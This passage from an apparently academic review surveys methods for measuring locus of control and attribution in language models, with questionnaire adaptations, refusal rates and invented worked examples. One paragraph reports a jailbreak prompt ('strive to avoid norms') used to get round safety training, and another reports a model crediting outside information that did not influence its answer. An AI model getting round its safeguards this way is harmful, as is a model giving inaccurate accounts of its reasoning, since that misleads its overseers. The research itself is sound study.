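Most human scales use ratings, and keeping the original format makes results easier to compare with earlier work. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, argue that ratings suit models badly because the respondent has to convert a view into a point on a scale, and small changes in context can affect that conversion. They had models choose between courses of action instead. The midpoint of a rating scale is also ambiguous. On a five-point scale, a model's 3 may mean "partly true" or "this does not apply to me". A separate "not applicable" option distinguishes the two but makes it easier for the model to avoid answering.

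The prompt should make clear who is answering. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) has three versions of the instructions: the model answers as a typical human would, answers as itself, or looks for something in its experience as a language model that corresponds to the subject of the item. The first version mostly tests what the model knows about people. The third lets a model answer items about feelings or the body, but each model may find a different counterpart. For example, one model might read "I get tired easily" as about long conversations and another as about repetitive requests, so their ratings would not be comparable.

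Even short instructions can contain hints. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) lists instructions modelled on those in earlier studies. One tells the model to make its best guess if unsure, which discourages refusals. Another includes an example statement about liking to spend time with others, which describes extraversion. A researcher should therefore fix the wording before seeing any scores and publish it in full.

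The researcher must next decide whether to put all the items in one conversation. Doing so is closer to how people fill in a questionnaire, and it lets the model interpret a word like "effort" the same way throughout. Serapio-García and colleagues presented each item separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. This also kept the prompt short, which helps because models tend to use the middle of a long text less well than its beginning and end. Separate items are the better default for measuring a stable tendency, but a shared conversation makes sense when the researcher wants to know how its history, such as several failed attempts at a task, affects the answers.

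One answer per item is too few, because the model may answer differently next time. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) collected 27 answers to each item by combining three system prompts, three temperatures and three runs, so its averages reflect variation across prompts and temperatures as well as random variation between runs. An average over repeated answers also agrees closely with one computed from the answer probabilities. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a correlation of .999 between the two on a questionnaire built from model behaviour.

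### When a model declines to answer

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires with 157 items in total. Each model answered them five times in Chinese and five in English, with every item in a fresh conversation. If a reply was empty, a refusal or impossible to match to an option, the software sent the item again, and recorded it as unanswered only after five failed attempts.

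Even so, the models left 13.3 per cent of the items unanswered. The figure ranged from 1.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, and every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. Models often declined items about extraversion (35.6 per cent on one questionnaire) and emotional stability (27.4 per cent), but rarely those about social dominance or excuses for wrongdoing (under 3.4 per cent). Shao and colleagues suggest that models respond more readily to value judgements than to descriptions of themselves. If so, models should skip fewer items on a scale about society, like Li, Li and Wan's fatalism questionnaire, than on one about the respondent's own life.

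Models also differ in which items they leave unanswered. From that pattern alone, a classifier identified which of the nine models had produced a set of answers 67 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. However, asking again after a refusal hides many of the refusals. If a model declines an item in 80 per cent of attempts and the researcher asks up to five times, the chance of five refusals in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the data would show an answer about two times out of three. Researchers who repeat a question should also report how often the first attempt failed.

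Another approach is to change the prompt so that the model refuses less. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 21 human scales, with 777 items in total, using a very light role-play prompt. The prompt, as quoted in the 2025 conference version (Xie, Ma and colleagues), tells the model that it is taking part in a psychological survey and should answer "based on your genuine feelings and thoughts". It gives the model no name, profession or history that could bias the answers.

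With this prompt, the share of valid answers rose from 70.1 to 90.4 per cent. GPT-4's share rose from 56.5 to 97.7 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 49.9 to 77.9 per cent. Xie and colleagues also tried a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, which included the instruction to "strive to avoid norms". It produced 81.5 per cent valid answers and distorted the scores more. They measured distortion as the average change from the score without any added prompt, as a percentage of the maximum score. Across 112 subscales, increases averaged 3.3 per cent and decreases 2.1 per cent with the lighter prompt, compared with 9.8 and 6.9 per cent with the jailbreak.

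A shift of 3.3 per cent is only about 0.17 points on a five-point item. But Xie and colleagues could calculate this shift only for items that the model had answered both with and without the role-play prompt. Items that it answered only because of the role-play have no earlier answer to compare with, and "genuine feelings" might matter most for these items. The low distortion figures therefore provide little evidence about the answers that the method adds.

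Xie and colleagues also translated the scales into seven other languages. Scores on 43 of the 112 subscales differed from the English ones by 5 to 20.2 per cent of the maximum in at least one language. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. General self-efficacy varied much less. Its average never differed from the English score by more than 2.9 per cent in the conference version of the paper, though averages over six models can hide opposite changes in individual ones. Software produced the translations and two researchers checked only a sample, so translation errors may explain some of the differences.

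Scoring is simple when every item has an answer. On a five-point scale, the researcher subtracts the rating of each reverse-worded item from 6 and then averages the items in each subscale. When answers were missing, Shao and colleagues averaged the valid ones that remained. This can mislead if a model declines the items on which it would have scored low. Nießen and colleagues advise against averaging an IE-4 subscale with a missing item and recommend statistical methods that account for the gap, such as multiple imputation, which fills it with several plausible values. These methods make sense for a person who skipped a question, but when a model responds that an item doesn't apply to it, they estimate an answer that may not exist.

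Some researchers have used other models as the norm group. *MindShift* (2025) adapted a clinical questionnaire with 567 true-or-false statements and standardised the scores on a population of language models, because average scores differed so much between models and people. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* gives provisional norms from 82 base models and 101 models with further training.

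### A simulated population

*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (Serapio-García et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) is the most complete attempt to run the checks psychologists expect on a human personality test given to models. It covered 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, including several families in more than one size. Six were base models and twelve were instruction-tuned. All are now old, but few later studies test as many aspects of validity at once.

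Most of these checks rely on correlations, which require respondents who differ. The researchers therefore created a simulated population for each model by varying the text around the items. They combined 50 short biographies, five introductory phrases such as "Thinking about the statement" and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 1,250 profiles. The biographies came from a collection of invented dialogue characters and included lines such as "I like to remodel homes". The researchers instructed the model to answer in a way that matched the biography.

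Each profile answered 419 items. Of these, 300 came from the IPIP-NEO, a Big Five inventory, and 44 from the Big Five Inventory (BFI). The other 75 measured related attributes such as aggression, mood, values and creativity. For PaLM models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options and recorded the most likely one. For the other models, they restricted the output to the permitted options. No model could refuse, and the answers involved no randomness. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that free text would give a more realistic picture of how people use these models.

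To check reliability, they calculated three coefficients for every trait and required all three to reach .70. The best known is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σₓ²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i across the profiles, and σₓ² is the variance of the total score. If profiles that score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies much more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1. Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned model, averaged in the mid to high .90s on all three coefficients. PaLM 62B, a base model of the same size, had alphas between −.55 and .67. A negative alpha means items meant to measure the same trait tended to move in opposite directions. This can happen when a model gives similar ratings to everything and the researcher then reverse-scores some of them.

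For convergent validity, IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait had to correlate at .60 or higher. For discriminant validity, this correlation had to exceed those with the other four traits by at least .40 on average. Without the second condition, a model that gave cheerful characters flattering scores on every trait could pass. The table shows the averages for some of the models.

| Model | Training | Same trait, two inventories | Margin over other traits |
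|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Instruction-tuned | .69 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Instruction-tuned | .59 | .15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | .82 | .39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | .28 | .09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | .84 | .28 |
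| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | .90 | .48 |

All six base models failed both conditions. Larger instruction-tuned models generally did better than smaller ones, but only five of the twelve instruction-tuned models reached an average margin of .40. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why the margin matters. Its scores on the two inventories agreed strongly for each trait, but its scores on different traits were also closely related, so it may partly have been sorting the characters by how likeable they were.

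The researchers tested criterion validity by checking whether relationships found in people also appeared in the models. For example, agreeableness in people correlates with low aggression, and openness with creativity. Larger instruction-tuned models mostly reproduced these relationships, while base models mostly did not. Because aggression was also measured by questionnaire, the result shows that a model can keep a character consistent across questionnaires, but not that the character would behave aggressively.

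The 1,250 profiles also represent only 50 characters, each repeated with 25 wordings. Serapio-García and colleagues cite this repetition as one reason not to rely on factor analysis of the data. More importantly, the differences between the profiles come from text the researchers supplied. High reliability shows that a model follows such text consistently, but the default assistant contributes no variation to the calculation. A locus of control study with the same design would show that a model can portray people with different control beliefs, but it would need other evidence about the assistant's own answers.

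In the second part of the study, the researchers used prompts to change the models' personality scores. They combined 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to describe nine levels of each trait. In eleven of the twelve models tested, questionnaire scores closely followed the requested level, with average rank correlations of at least .80. Between the lowest and highest levels, the median score moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 in Flan-PaLM 540B, but by only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct. Setting all five traits at once was harder. For example, Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set that trait alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five.

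Finally, the researchers tested whether these changes carried over to writing. They had the largest model in each of four families write social media posts using the same 2,250 profiles (45 trait levels combined with 50 biographies). A separate program that estimates personality from text then rated the posts. Its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. Posts often contained words like "hate" and "depressed" when the profile had extremely high neuroticism, and words like "happy" and "relaxing" when it had extremely low neuroticism.

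This is better evidence than another questionnaire because the difference was visible in the posts. But the comparison with people is biased in the models' favour. The researchers spread the profiles evenly over nine levels, including extremes that few people reach, and a wider range of scores tends to raise a correlation. The same adjectives also shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts. A model told to be extremely anxious will rate itself as anxious and write anxious posts, even if its answers without that instruction don't predict how it writes. The test supports using the questionnaire to check whether a persona prompt has worked. To support a claim about the default assistant, researchers would need to compare scores with behaviour across models that were given no persona prompt.

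### Scenarios in place of statements

Lee and colleagues changed the items much more. Their test, TRAIT, starts with 71 statements from the BFI and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), a questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions. For each description, it then picked five everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge and wrote a question about each, for a total of 8,000. Every question has four possible answers, two typical of someone high on the trait and two of someone low on it.

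One question was adapted from the statement "I'm outgoing and sociable". In it, a user who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. The options include walking alone and keeping the walks social. Two psychology professionals judged whether each answer in a sample of 200 items was high or low on the trait, and they matched the intended label 97.5 per cent of the time.

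Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with the human questionnaires on eight models, mostly small ones. They recorded refusals both when models answered in free text and when they had to pick an option. They also told models to have a high or low level of a trait and counted how often the score moved in the instructed direction, a measure they call internal validity. All figures in the table are percentages.

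| Test | Refusals, free text | Refusals, multiple choice | Score moved as instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 53.9 | 30.8 | 45.0 |
| IPIP-NEO | 49.5 | 28.1 | 40.0 |
| TRAIT, Big Five questions | 3.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| SD-3 | 45.7 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| TRAIT, Dark Triad questions | 3.3 | 0.0 | 83.3 |

TRAIT almost eliminates refusals, probably because giving advice is an assistant's normal work. The light prompt in *AIPsychoBench* still left about a tenth of the items without a valid answer, but the two results are not directly comparable because the models and questionnaires differed. The prompt does keep the human items intact, while TRAIT replaces their wording and so loses much of the evidence that psychologists have collected for them.

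The IPIP-NEO's 40 per cent seems inconsistent with the results of Serapio-García and colleagues, whose scores on the same inventory closely followed the prompts. They used detailed lists of adjectives and made refusal impossible, while Lee and colleagues used a short instruction, such as to act as an assistant with high extraversion. The two groups also tested different models. An inventory can therefore look valid or invalid depending on how researchers prompt the model and record its answers.

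TRAIT also changes what the score means. Someone who says they walk to clear their mind strongly implies that they want to be alone, so a model that recommends walking alone may just have understood the question. Lee and colleagues found that models often chose a "high" answer in two or three of the five situations written for each description, and rarely in all or none. They interpret this as human-like sensitivity to context, but it could equally mean that the answers mainly reflect what is good advice in each case. A locus of control version would have the same difficulty, because advising a user to revise harder after a failed exam might reflect a belief in personal control or just the fact that revision is the part the user can change.

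### The IE-4 for an assistant with tools

The table illustrates these choices with one possible adaptation of the four IE-4 items. The hypothetical respondent is an assistant that can search the web, edit files and run code, and the outcomes are the results of tasks that users give it.

| Original item | Rewritten item | Reversed partner |
|---|---|---|
| I'm my own boss (internal) | I decide how to carry out the tasks that users give me | I have little say in how I carry out the tasks that users give me |
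| If I work hard, I will succeed (internal) | If I check my work and try other approaches, I will complete the task | Checking my work and trying other approaches makes little difference to whether I complete the task |
| What I do is mainly determined by others (external) | Whether I complete a task depends mainly on users, developers or other people | Users, developers and other people have little influence on whether I complete a task |
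| Fate often gets in the way of my plans (external) | Chance events, such as a website being down, often stop me from completing a task | Chance events, such as a website being down, rarely stop me from completing a task |

The first rewrite replaces independence in life with freedom to choose a method. Almost any assistant with tools could agree with the new item. The item also describes an act rather than its outcome, so it is closer to perceived behavioural control than to locus of control.

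The second item stays closest to the original because it keeps the "if". It replaces hard work with two things an assistant can do. However, it also narrows success from what may be a person's whole career to one task. The rating will depend on whether the model answers for easy or hard tasks, so a researcher might need to name the kind of task.

The third item changes most, from asking who determines the respondent's actions to asking who determines the results. The new wording fits Rotter's definition of locus of control better, but it is a different question, so the evidence collected for the German and English items no longer applies to it.

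The fourth item replaces fate with an ordinary accident. A person who believes in fate may think that some things are meant to happen, but a website failure doesn't imply that. The new item is closer to an estimate of how often something goes wrong. An assistant that works with an unreliable website should agree with the item, and a researcher could check its answer against the computer's records.

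The prompt stays the same for all eight statements, and each one goes into a fresh conversation:

> You are an AI assistant. You can search the web, read and edit files, and run code. The statement below is about the tasks that users give you. To what extent does it apply to you? Answer with a number from 1 (does not apply at all) to 5 (applies completely). If the statement cannot apply to you, answer NA. Give only the number or NA.
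>
> Statement: [one of the eight statements]

The description of the tools has to match the system being tested, or the model's ratings will apply to an assistant that doesn't exist. The prompt keeps the IE-4's five-point format and end labels, and it doesn't ask for feelings or tell the model to guess. Suppose the researcher presents each statement ten times at a temperature of 1, which takes 80 conversations. The average ratings below are invented.

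| Item | Rating | Partner's rating | Partner reversed (6 − rating) | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the method | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Checking and trying again | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Other people | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Chance events | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Each item's score is the average of its rating and its partner item's reversed rating. The internal score is 4.05, the average of 3.8 and 4.3, and the external score is 2.65, the average of 3.2 and 2.1. The researcher keeps the two scores separate, as in the original IE-4.

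Suppose also that the model answered NA in two of the ten runs for the first partner, so the 2.5 is an average of eight ratings. The internal score would have been 4.13 if both missing answers had been 1, and 3.93 if both had been 5, so the missing answers make little difference here. If the model had answered NA in eight of the ten runs, the researcher would have done better to report that the item did not work.

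The external score has a more serious problem, because the model tended to agree both that other people mainly determine whether it completes a task and that they have little influence on it. Averaging these contradictory answers produces a moderate 3.2. Without the partner items, the external score would have been 3.0 and the contradiction would have gone unnoticed. The researcher should report the item about chance separately and rewrite the one about other people, perhaps with separate statements for users and developers.

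The internal score of 4.05 is about twice the 2 that the assistant in the earlier invented example would get by answering the original items literally. The assistant's beliefs need not have changed to produce this difference, because the new items are about things an assistant can do. A useful comparison would therefore be with other assistants that have the same tools and answer the same eight statements, not with people.

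## Inferring control beliefs from explanations and predictions

A researcher can tell a model that a task has failed and ask why, or describe a task and ask for the chance of success, then infer the model's belief about control from its answer. Unlike asking the model to rate statements about itself, this gives it no general statement about control to agree with.

An explanation or prediction is evidence of a control belief only if it differs from what the facts support, so the researcher must know the facts, as in the example of the student who blamed unfair exam questions.

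### Predicting its own success

An illusion of control is an expectation of personal success that is higher than the objective probability warrants. The psychologist Ellen Langer, who named it in 1975, reported that people become overconfident when a situation has features typical of skilled activities, such as competition, choice, familiarity and involvement.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for this illusion and 29 other biases. The prompt tells the model that an organisation has hired it to supervise a business activity that typically succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Most versions add one of Langer's features, such as full freedom to decide how to run the activity. The model then picks its own probability of success from 11 options between 0 and 100 per cent. Any answer above 50 per cent counts as an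 illusion of control.

The whole battery uses one scoring formula, which in its most common form is:

m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two values being compared, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a human-like bias. An estimate of 60, compared with the stated 50, would score (60 − 50)/60, or 0.17. GPT-4o averaged 0.15, which on this reading corresponds to a typical estimate of about 59 per cent.

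An excess of nine points is small and could well be justified. Unlike choosing your own lottery numbers, choosing how to run a project can improve your odds of success, and so can knowing the activity well. The 50 per cent is also an average over good and bad supervisors, and a capable model may have reason to expect to do better.

This test is now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models, and a brief search found no direct replication. Later studies have compared models' predictions of their own performance with their results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming tasks in a row as paid contracts, selected so that the model had a 50 per cent chance of being able to solve each one. The model earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed, and it learned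 the result of every contract it accepted. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average predicted chance of success was above 50 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became somewhat less optimistic and learned to accept only about half of the contracts, while GPT-4.1 barely changed.

The model's ability can't justify these predictions, because the 50 per cent is its own success rate. However, the model may be misjudging the tasks. If it overlooks a difficult detail in the instructions, it will overestimate its chances whatever it believes about control in general. The result is therefore closer to misplaced self-efficacy, which the questionnaires described earlier try to measure directly. Newer models also overestimate their chances. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of solving command-line tasks before starting. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the average prediction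 exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

Ability makes no difference on a slot machine, so gambling is a better setting for detecting an illusion of control. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a machine that paid three times the bet in 30 per cent of rounds, so the average loss was 10 per cent of each bet. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. Depending on the model, between 0 and 3.1 per cent of games ended in bankruptcy when the bet was fixed at $10, and between 5 and 72 per cent did when the models chose their own bets.

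A follow-up with Llama 3.1 8B suggests that this comes from chasing losses rather than from an illusion of control, even though choice is one of Langer's features. The bankruptcy rate was 2 per cent when the software set the bet, 5 per cent when the model chose one bet at the start and had to keep it, and 85 per cent when the model could choose again every round. Choosing a bet therefore mattered little until the model could raise it after a loss, and a gambler can do that without believing that they influence the machine.

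Lee, Shin and colleagues also used keywords to search the models' reasoning for signs of an illusion of control, such as the idea that small bets work better. They found more of these signs when the prompt told the model to set its own target, but no human readers had validated the keywords. A more direct test would ask the model for the probability of winning, once after it had chosen the bet and once after the software had chosen it.

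### Explaining its own successes and failures

People show a self-serving bias when they credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances. Malberg and colleagues tested for this bias with two prompts about the same task. They told the model that it had failed in one prompt and succeeded in the other, and each time asked it to rate from 1 to 7 how far internal factors explained its performance. A model that answers 5 after success and 2 after failure scores (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6. GPT-4o's average score was 0.59.

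This score measures a difference between two explanations, not locus of control. A model that always answers 7 and one that always answers 2 both score zero, although the first gives strongly internal explanations and the second strongly external ones. The average of the two ratings would be closer to locus of control.

Even a large difference need not be a bias. The model never performed the task, so it has to guess what happened, and a sensible guess depends on the outcome. If it usually succeeds at such tasks, a failure suggests that something unusual happened, such as missing information. A researcher could check for bias by asking the model the same questions about another system with the same record of success. If the difference is just as large, it is not a bias in the model's own favour.

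Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked models to explain answers they had actually given. Six models tried to match three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45 years old. Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked each model what had led it to its choices. Phrases blaming the text or the set-up appeared in only 4 of 603 sessions.

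That count includes sessions in which the model made no mistakes, and so had nothing to explain. Models made at least one mistake in 136 of the 219 sessions with the plainest prompt. Even if all four cases of external blame followed mistakes, they would still have appeared in only about 3 per cent of those 136 sessions. GPT-4o, which had scored 0.59 on the self-serving bias test, never used such phrases in 114 sessions, although it often made mistakes.

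The two results may differ because one test used ratings of an imagined failure and the other used free-form explanations of a real one. Lee also counted matches to a fixed list of phrases, which would miss milder ways of blaming the text, and used the same three texts throughout. Politeness may also matter, since DeepSeek V4 began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. An assistant that has just been corrected may accept blame because users expect it to, whatever its answers would otherwise imply about control.

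A model's explanation may also be wrong about what shaped its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) used counterfactual versions of questions to test whether outside information, such as a tool's output, had influenced a model's answer. When the information had no influence, Qwen3-8B still credited it in about half the cases.

### One failure seen from two roles

A man who arrives late may blame the traffic, while a colleague who sees him arrive may think he is lazy. Psychologists call this difference actor-observer asymmetry. The battery by Malberg and colleagues tested for it using explanations of a controversial action, and GPT-4o scored a modest 0.18.

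Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether a model's role changes how it explains failed tasks. GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of failures with deliberately unclear causes, such as a program that might have failed because of a coding error or because the instructions were vague. In half of the records, an agent had worked for a human user, and in the other half, one agent had carried out a task that another had planned. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent reflecting on its own work and once as an outside reviewer, with only the system prompt changed. Each time, it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault of the agent, and an external one.

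The table shows the number of cases out of 100. An expected switch means the model chose an external cause when it was the actor and an internal one when it was the observer, and a reverse switch means the opposite. The table leaves out cases with an external cause in both roles.

| Model | User and agent: expected switch | User and agent: reverse switch | User and agent: internal both times | Two agents: expected switch | Two agents: reverse switch | Two agents: internal both times |
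|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 94 | 23 | 3 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 72 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17 | 1 | 79 | 23 | 5 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 83 | 31 | 8 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 51 | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 74 | 25 | 4 | 28 |

The reverse switches matter because a model that answered inconsistently at random would switch about equally often in both directions. When the other party was a user, GPT-5 switched 22 times in the expected direction and once in reverse, so its role clearly affected its answers. GPT-5.1 switched only 5 times in the expected direction and once in reverse, which could easily be chance. With two agents, it switched 23 times in the expected direction and 3 times in reverse, which is unlikely to be chance.

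GPT-5.1 also blamed the agent in both roles in 94 cases when the alternative was to blame a user, but in only 42 when the alternative was to blame another agent. If the 94 cases reflected a general belief that agents determine their own results, we would expect a similar number in both settings. The records describe different failures, so the comparison isn't exact, but reluctance to blame users seems a more likely explanation than a strong internal locus of control.

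The tested model was also only assigned the actor's role and hadn't carried out the failed task itself. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a similar effect of ownership, in which models judged identical outputs differently depending on whether they or someone else had produced them. An auditor's job is partly to find faults, so a model in the observer's role may blame the agent more because it is following its instructions.

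In a second experiment, Li, Wu and colleagues used failures with known causes. An agent answered questions using evidence that an earlier stage had retrieved. A failure was external if necessary evidence was missing, and internal if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong. On one set of questions, QwQ-32B gave the correct diagnosis in 54.9 per cent of cases and changed its diagnosis between the actor and observer roles in 18.1 per cent. Here the prompts explicitly told the model to be defensive as the actor and critical as the observer, so it may have changed some diagnoses because it was following the prompt.

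Researchers can still measure control beliefs better when they know what caused each failure. Suppose a model blames itself for 80 per cent of the failures it caused and 60 per cent of the failures caused by missing evidence (invented figures). The 20-point difference shows that the model can partly tell the causes apart, while the 60 per cent shows that it often blames itself when the facts don't support it. A researcher who only counted internal explanations couldn't separate the model's ability to tell causes apart from its tendency to blame itself.

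### Explaining other people's outcomes

Models can also explain events in which they played no part. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave models short descriptions of people who had succeeded or failed in areas such as education, sport and work. In one, a Chinese person named Wei has won a national maths competition. The model chooses between effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. The score compares the probabilities it gives to the internal and external causes:

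d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

If the probabilities were .4, .3, .2 and .1, for example, d would be .7 − .3, or .4. A positive score means the model favours internal causes. The benchmark contains about 140,000 prompts, whose names and descriptions vary by gender, nationality, race and religion.

Raj and colleagues found that models tended to explain people's successes by internal causes (effort or ability) and their failures by external ones (difficulty or luck). Aya Expanse 8B, however, favoured external causes for both successes and failures, while Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B favoured internal ones. The researchers also compared Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and report a shift from external to internal causes as size increases.

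The shift doesn't necessarily mean that larger models believe more strongly in personal control. The three Llama models come from different releases, so they may differ in training as well as size. Larger models may also understand the descriptions better. For example, hardly anyone wins a national maths competition by luck, so an internal explanation of Wei's success is more plausible.

The score also counts ability and effort as equally internal, although they can imply different control beliefs. A student who thinks she failed chemistry because she didn't study can study next time. If she thinks she failed because she has no talent for it, her explanation is just as internal, but she may see little point in trying. Locus of control is a belief about one's own actions, and effort is closer to this than ability is, so a study of control beliefs should report effort separately.

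Like Li, Li and Wan's fatalism questionnaire, this task concerns only the model's theory of other people, and that theory may vary with the person described. Models gave more internal explanations for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups, and often gave internal explanations for the failures of people described as Russian, French, German, Japanese or Korean. An average over all these people would hide such differences.

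### Judging a cause from data

The cause of a single success or failure is often open to dispute. In a contingency judgement task, the respondent sees many cases and judges whether a possible cause makes any difference to the outcome. The correct answer depends on a quantity called delta P:

ΔP = P(outcome with the cause) − P(outcome without the cause)

Suppose a doctor has the following records for 60 patients.

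| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Did not take it | 15 | 5 | 75% |

Here ΔP = .75 − .75 = 0, so the records give no reason to think the medicine works. But someone who notices only the 30 patients who took it and recovered may conclude that it does, a mistake called an illusion of causality.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 such sets of records, each with 20 to 100 patients and a ΔP of zero. The prompt usually cast the model as a doctor working with an unproven drug and asked how effective the drug was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 0. GPT-4o mini averaged 75.7 and never answered 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 40.5 and answered 0 in 4.6 per cent of cases, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 33.1 and answered 0 in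 20.5 per cent.

Prior information about treatments can't explain the overall result. Some scenarios involved established treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, and a high rating is reasonable there because the model has information about the drug beyond what the records show. But ratings for invented medicines were no lower, and if anything slightly higher.

The rating scale may explain part of it. The prompt described 50 as "quite effective", so a model that chose the middle to be cautious would seem to have a strong illusion. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may avoid extreme answers. An earlier study with the same main title, by Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), also suggests that the format matters, although its task differed in other ways too. When the same three models wrote news headlines about studies that had found only correlations, most of the headlines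 didn't imply a cause. Between 17.5 and 35.4 per cent did, while an earlier analysis of press releases written by people had found 22 per cent.

In the medical task, the model only reads records, so its rating measures a belief about a drug rather than about its own or anyone else's control. In some human versions, participants decide in each round whether to introduce the cause, so their ratings measure beliefs about their own control. Researchers could adapt this for an agent that downloads files from an unreliable server. Before each attempt, the agent would choose whether to wait a minute, and afterwards it would rate how much waiting helped. If the researcher makes the server fail at random, neither waiting nor skill can help. A high rating would then overstate the agent's control, if the attempts it saw also showed no benefit from waiting.

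### Testing the tasks on a known belief

Before using any of these tasks on a default assistant, a researcher could check whether the task detects a control belief supplied in the prompt. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to create 20 agents that simulated people. They had half the agents believe that outcomes depended on their own actions, and the other half that outcomes depended on external factors. The agents then took part in a simulated version of a learned helplessness experiment in which human participants who had first heard a noise they couldn't stop later had to stop another one.

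Among agents that had first faced a noise they could not stop, those with the internal belief succeeded in 40 per cent of cases and those with the external belief in 17 per cent. The figures for people were 34 and 18 per cent. However, these agents also had added components for simulating emotion and reflecting on themselves. Without those components, the success rates were 83 and 78 per cent, so the assigned belief made little difference.

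The same check would work for the explanation tasks. A researcher could tell a model that its results depend mostly on its own choices, or mostly on chance, and then ask it to explain a mixed set of successes and failures with known causes. If the explanations hardly differed between the two cases, the task would be too insensitive to measure an unstated belief. Otherwise, the researcher could go on to use it on the default assistant.

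## Checking whether scores repeat

The adapted IE-4 gave an invented assistant an internal score of 4.05. Another researcher may get a different score after rerunning the same prompt, rewording an item or testing the assistant's next version. These raise separate questions about reliability, and a score can be reliable in one respect but not another. The table lists the usual questions and what a large change in the score most likely means for each.

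| What differs the second time | What a large change in the score would mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Each score contains a lot of random variation, so the researcher needs to average more runs |
| Wording of the items | The score depends on particular sentences, which the model may have seen in training, or the new sentences mean something else |
| Order or labels of the options | The model partly chooses by position or label |
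| Language | The translation altered the items, or the model answers differently in that language |
| Day | The developer changed the model or its settings, or the first score was partly chance |
| Earlier conversation | The score describes a temporary state of the assistant |
| Version of the model | The old score no longer describes the current model |

Reordering the options is an especially strict check because the question keeps the same meaning. Suppose a model always picks the second of five options. Its answer counts as a 2 if the list starts with "does not apply at all" and as a 4 if the list starts with "applies completely". The average of 3 looks like a moderate view, even though the model chose only by position.

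If scores change between languages or versions, the questionnaire may be correctly measuring a real difference. Such a change limits how widely a result applies, but it doesn't discredit the questionnaire. A researcher who tested an assistant only in English can still describe how it answers in English.

### Running the same prompt again

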